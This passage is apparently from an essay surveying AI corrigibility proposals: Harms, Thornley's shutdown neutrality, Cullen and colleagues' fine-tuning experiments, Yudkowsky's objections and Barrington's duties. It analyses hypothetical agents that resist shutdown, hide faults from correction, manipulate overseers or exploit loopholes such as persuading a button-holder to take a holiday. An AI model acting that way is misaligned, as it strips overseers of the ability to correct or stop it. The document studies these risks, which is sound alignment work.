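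2. An agent that learns to do what its overseers would approve of will learn these preferences, even if it is wrong about much else.
3. It will therefore help its overseers find its remaining faults.
4. Each correction makes it better at helping with the next.

An agent with slightly wrong values and no interest in correction would instead protect the mistake.

Suppose an agent has 100 faults. Each round of review fixes half of those that remain, and the repairs introduce two new ones. The number of faults settles at four, whatever the starting number. If each round fixed only 1% of the faults, the number would rise towards 200. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third step. Friedl and colleagues' 2026 impossibility theorem casts doubt on that step, because training on an evaluator's judgements can produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. Such an agent would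 help people find only the faults they could already see.

Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only aim. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) argues that human values are hard to encode because they are tacit, depend on context and change over time, so developers should build systems whose own motivation is to remain under human control. If an agent also has a task, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh its corrigibility, as happens with Nayebi's weights if a job is worth 400. An agent with no other aim has nothing to trade corrigibility against, and would do useful work because people told it to.

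This makes the definition of "control" matter more, because no other goal would limit the effects of a mistake in it. An agent whose only aim was to keep its operator in control might discourage the operator from retiring. It would also need to distinguish an operator who is in control from one who merely feels in control, which brings back the problem of manipulation.

Thornley's claim is narrower, and researchers have already tested part of it. He argues that neutrality about run length avoids three common problems in training:

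- Trainers may reward the wrong behaviour. If they aim for full alignment, or even for a reliable aversion to manipulating the shutdown button, they might accidentally reward things they don't want, including covert manipulation of the button. The reward for neutrality depends on how often the agent has chosen each run length, which a program can record, and Thornley calls it "almost hard-codable".
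- The agent may learn a different goal that fits the training equally well. Thornley thinks this is less likely when the intended goal is simple.
- The agent may learn a bad goal and hide it to avoid correction. Thornley would start training for neutrality before the agent was likely to be capable of this, and would never reward it for preferring a longer run.

The first point seems right. The newer experiments by Cullen and colleagues give mixed evidence on the second. They fine-tuned two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 2,048 questions about choices between short and long runs. They then asked 500 questions of a kind the models hadn't seen in training. As in the earlier test with an overseer, a neutral agent would never choose to influence when shutdown happens.

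| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Questions where this was the most likely answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, then 0.30 | 59.4%, then 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, then 0.23 | 53.0%, then 0% |

In the earlier test, a smaller model influenced its overseer 47% of the time, so it might have been choosing at random. These results partly answer that worry, because both probabilities are now well below one half. But Cullen and colleagues also asked control questions in which influencing shutdown gave a better score for every run length, so a neutral agent should have done it. Qwen favoured doing so, while Llama remained reluctant. Llama seems to have learned something closer to "don't influence shutdown", which is harmless here but isn't the rule the researchers were trying to teach, even though that rule is simple.

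Thornley's proposal is simpler partly because it aims only to make agents shutdownable, not corrigible in the sense of Soares and colleagues. He expects that agents would need separate training to repair the shutdown button and to build only corrigible subagents. An agent's preferences among runs of the same length could still be misaligned, and people would have to correct them after shutting it down.

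### Whether goal-directed reasoning works against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, has taken a more pessimistic view. He once suggested that corrigibility might have a compact core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, so that aliens building a corrigible machine would arrive at the same principle. That would make it simpler than alignment in the first two senses. His 2022 objection mostly concerns the third sense. He argued that an agent that is good at achieving goals in general will notice that shutdown and correction would stop it from achieving them. Training it to be more capable strengthens this reasoning, so corrigibility has to survive as an exception that the rest of the agent's reasoning works against. He also warned that some of this reasoning may appear only in very capable systems, after tests on weaker ones have gone well.

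*The Veto Variable* develops a similar argument and states its premises exactly, which makes it easier to see how an agent could fall outside the argument. One premise is that the agent has complete preferences, and the paper acknowledges that this excludes Thornley's agents, whose preferences are incomplete. Another is that the agent sees no value in being corrected. This premise would not hold for the agent Harms proposes, which would want only to remain correctable, so its goal-directed reasoning would support correction.

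Thornley lists several reasons to doubt that a capable agent would continue to lack a preference between run lengths. Agents generally have reason to protect the preferences they have, but this gives them no reason to protect the *absence* of a preference. Agents with incomplete preferences can avoid choices that leave them worse off by every standard they hold, but the policies that achieve this make them act as if they were gradually completing their preferences. After a wide enough variety of choices, they may behave like agents with complete preferences. Thornley tentatively replies that acquiring a preference between run lengths would use resources without improving the outcome at any length, so a neutral agent wouldn't do it.

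This reply answers Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning as such, but not his warning about very capable systems. Cullen and colleagues trained small models, and their experiments can't show whether an agent able to reconsider its own preferences would remain neutral.

### Manipulation depends on values

A definition of corrigibility that covered the whole informal idea would have to rule out manipulation without banning all influence on people's requests. Separating acceptable from unacceptable influence is hard without referring to what people value.

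Suppose the chatbot truthfully tells its users that the conversation is free and that they can leave at any time, but doesn't mention that the provider stores everything they write. A user who doesn't care about privacy has missed nothing important. A user who does care might have asked the chatbot to stop. Whether the omission was manipulative depends on which facts matter to the user, and therefore on U, the user's utility function. Nayebi's truthfulness utility can be computed without this information because it depends only on whether each statement is true, so the chatbot gets the maximum score with both users.

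Carey and Everitt judge manipulation by its effect on vigilance, and this test also requires the human's utility, U. The indifference methods and neutrality don't require U, but they allow manipulation that benefits the agent for reasons unrelated to shutdown. All six methods in the table that don't use U share this weakness in some form. No theorem cited here shows that the weakness is unavoidable, but the pattern suggests that ruling out manipulation is the part of corrigibility that is hardest to define without referring to human values.

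Designers could ask people whether they approve of how an agent has influenced them, as Christiano's argument suggests. This detects clumsy manipulation but can miss successful manipulation, because the manipulated person may approve of the influence.

Knowing what is good for people might not solve the problem either. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent that aims at the total welfare of a population in which only a few people can override it. If 100 overseers serve 8 billion people and everyone's welfare counts equally, then ruining the overseers' lives completely would lower the total by one part in 80 million. Quietly managing their decisions would lower it by less. The agent could therefore gain by taking control of its overseers even though its goal is correct. This assumes that the harm is confined to the overseers and that the agent expects no benefit from their corrections. Under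 these assumptions, full alignment with human welfare wouldn't include corrigibility, and a designer who wanted both would have to specify the overseers' authority separately.

### Duties and loopholes

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes giving agents duties that no amount of value can outweigh. An agent would have a duty not to interfere with the pressing of its shutdown button and a duty to shut down once someone presses it. Because it could still prefer that nobody press the button, designers wouldn't have to balance its rewards to make it exactly indifferent, which Barrington considers nearly impossible.

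He concedes that this "reduces corrigibility to the more general task of alignment". The agent still wants to keep running, so it has a motive to find loopholes. If its duty covered only the button, for example, it might persuade the person responsible for pressing it to take a holiday. Designers would have to state the duties precisely and make sure training instilled them.

Specifying two duties could be a much smaller problem than specifying all of human value, though it is the same kind of problem. Its size depends largely on how hard it is to define "interfere", which has to cover manipulation.

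The duties also need a rule for risk, because almost any action has some chance of interfering with the button. Barrington's agent calculates the expected violation and rounds it. Suppose interference counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A plan with a 4% chance of interference rounds to zero, so the agent may choose it if it is useful enough. A plan with a 6% chance rounds to −0.1, and the agent rejects it if a plan that rounds to zero is available. Twenty-five plans with a 4% chance each would lead to one interference on average, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks. Someone still has to choose the rounding unit, which means deciding how much loss of oversight is acceptable in exchange for useful work.

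An agent with less reason to look for loopholes may not need such precisely defined duties. Thornley gives the example of an off switch with ten broken wires. Its designers train an agent to want to repair the switch, but the training is slightly inaccurate, and connecting nine wires satisfies the agent completely. An agent that maximises money would leave the tenth wire unconnected, because a working switch makes an early shutdown more likely. A neutral agent has no such reason, so if connecting all ten wires takes no more work than connecting nine, it has no incentive to stop at nine. But if the tenth wire takes extra work, the neutral agent will leave it unconnected too.
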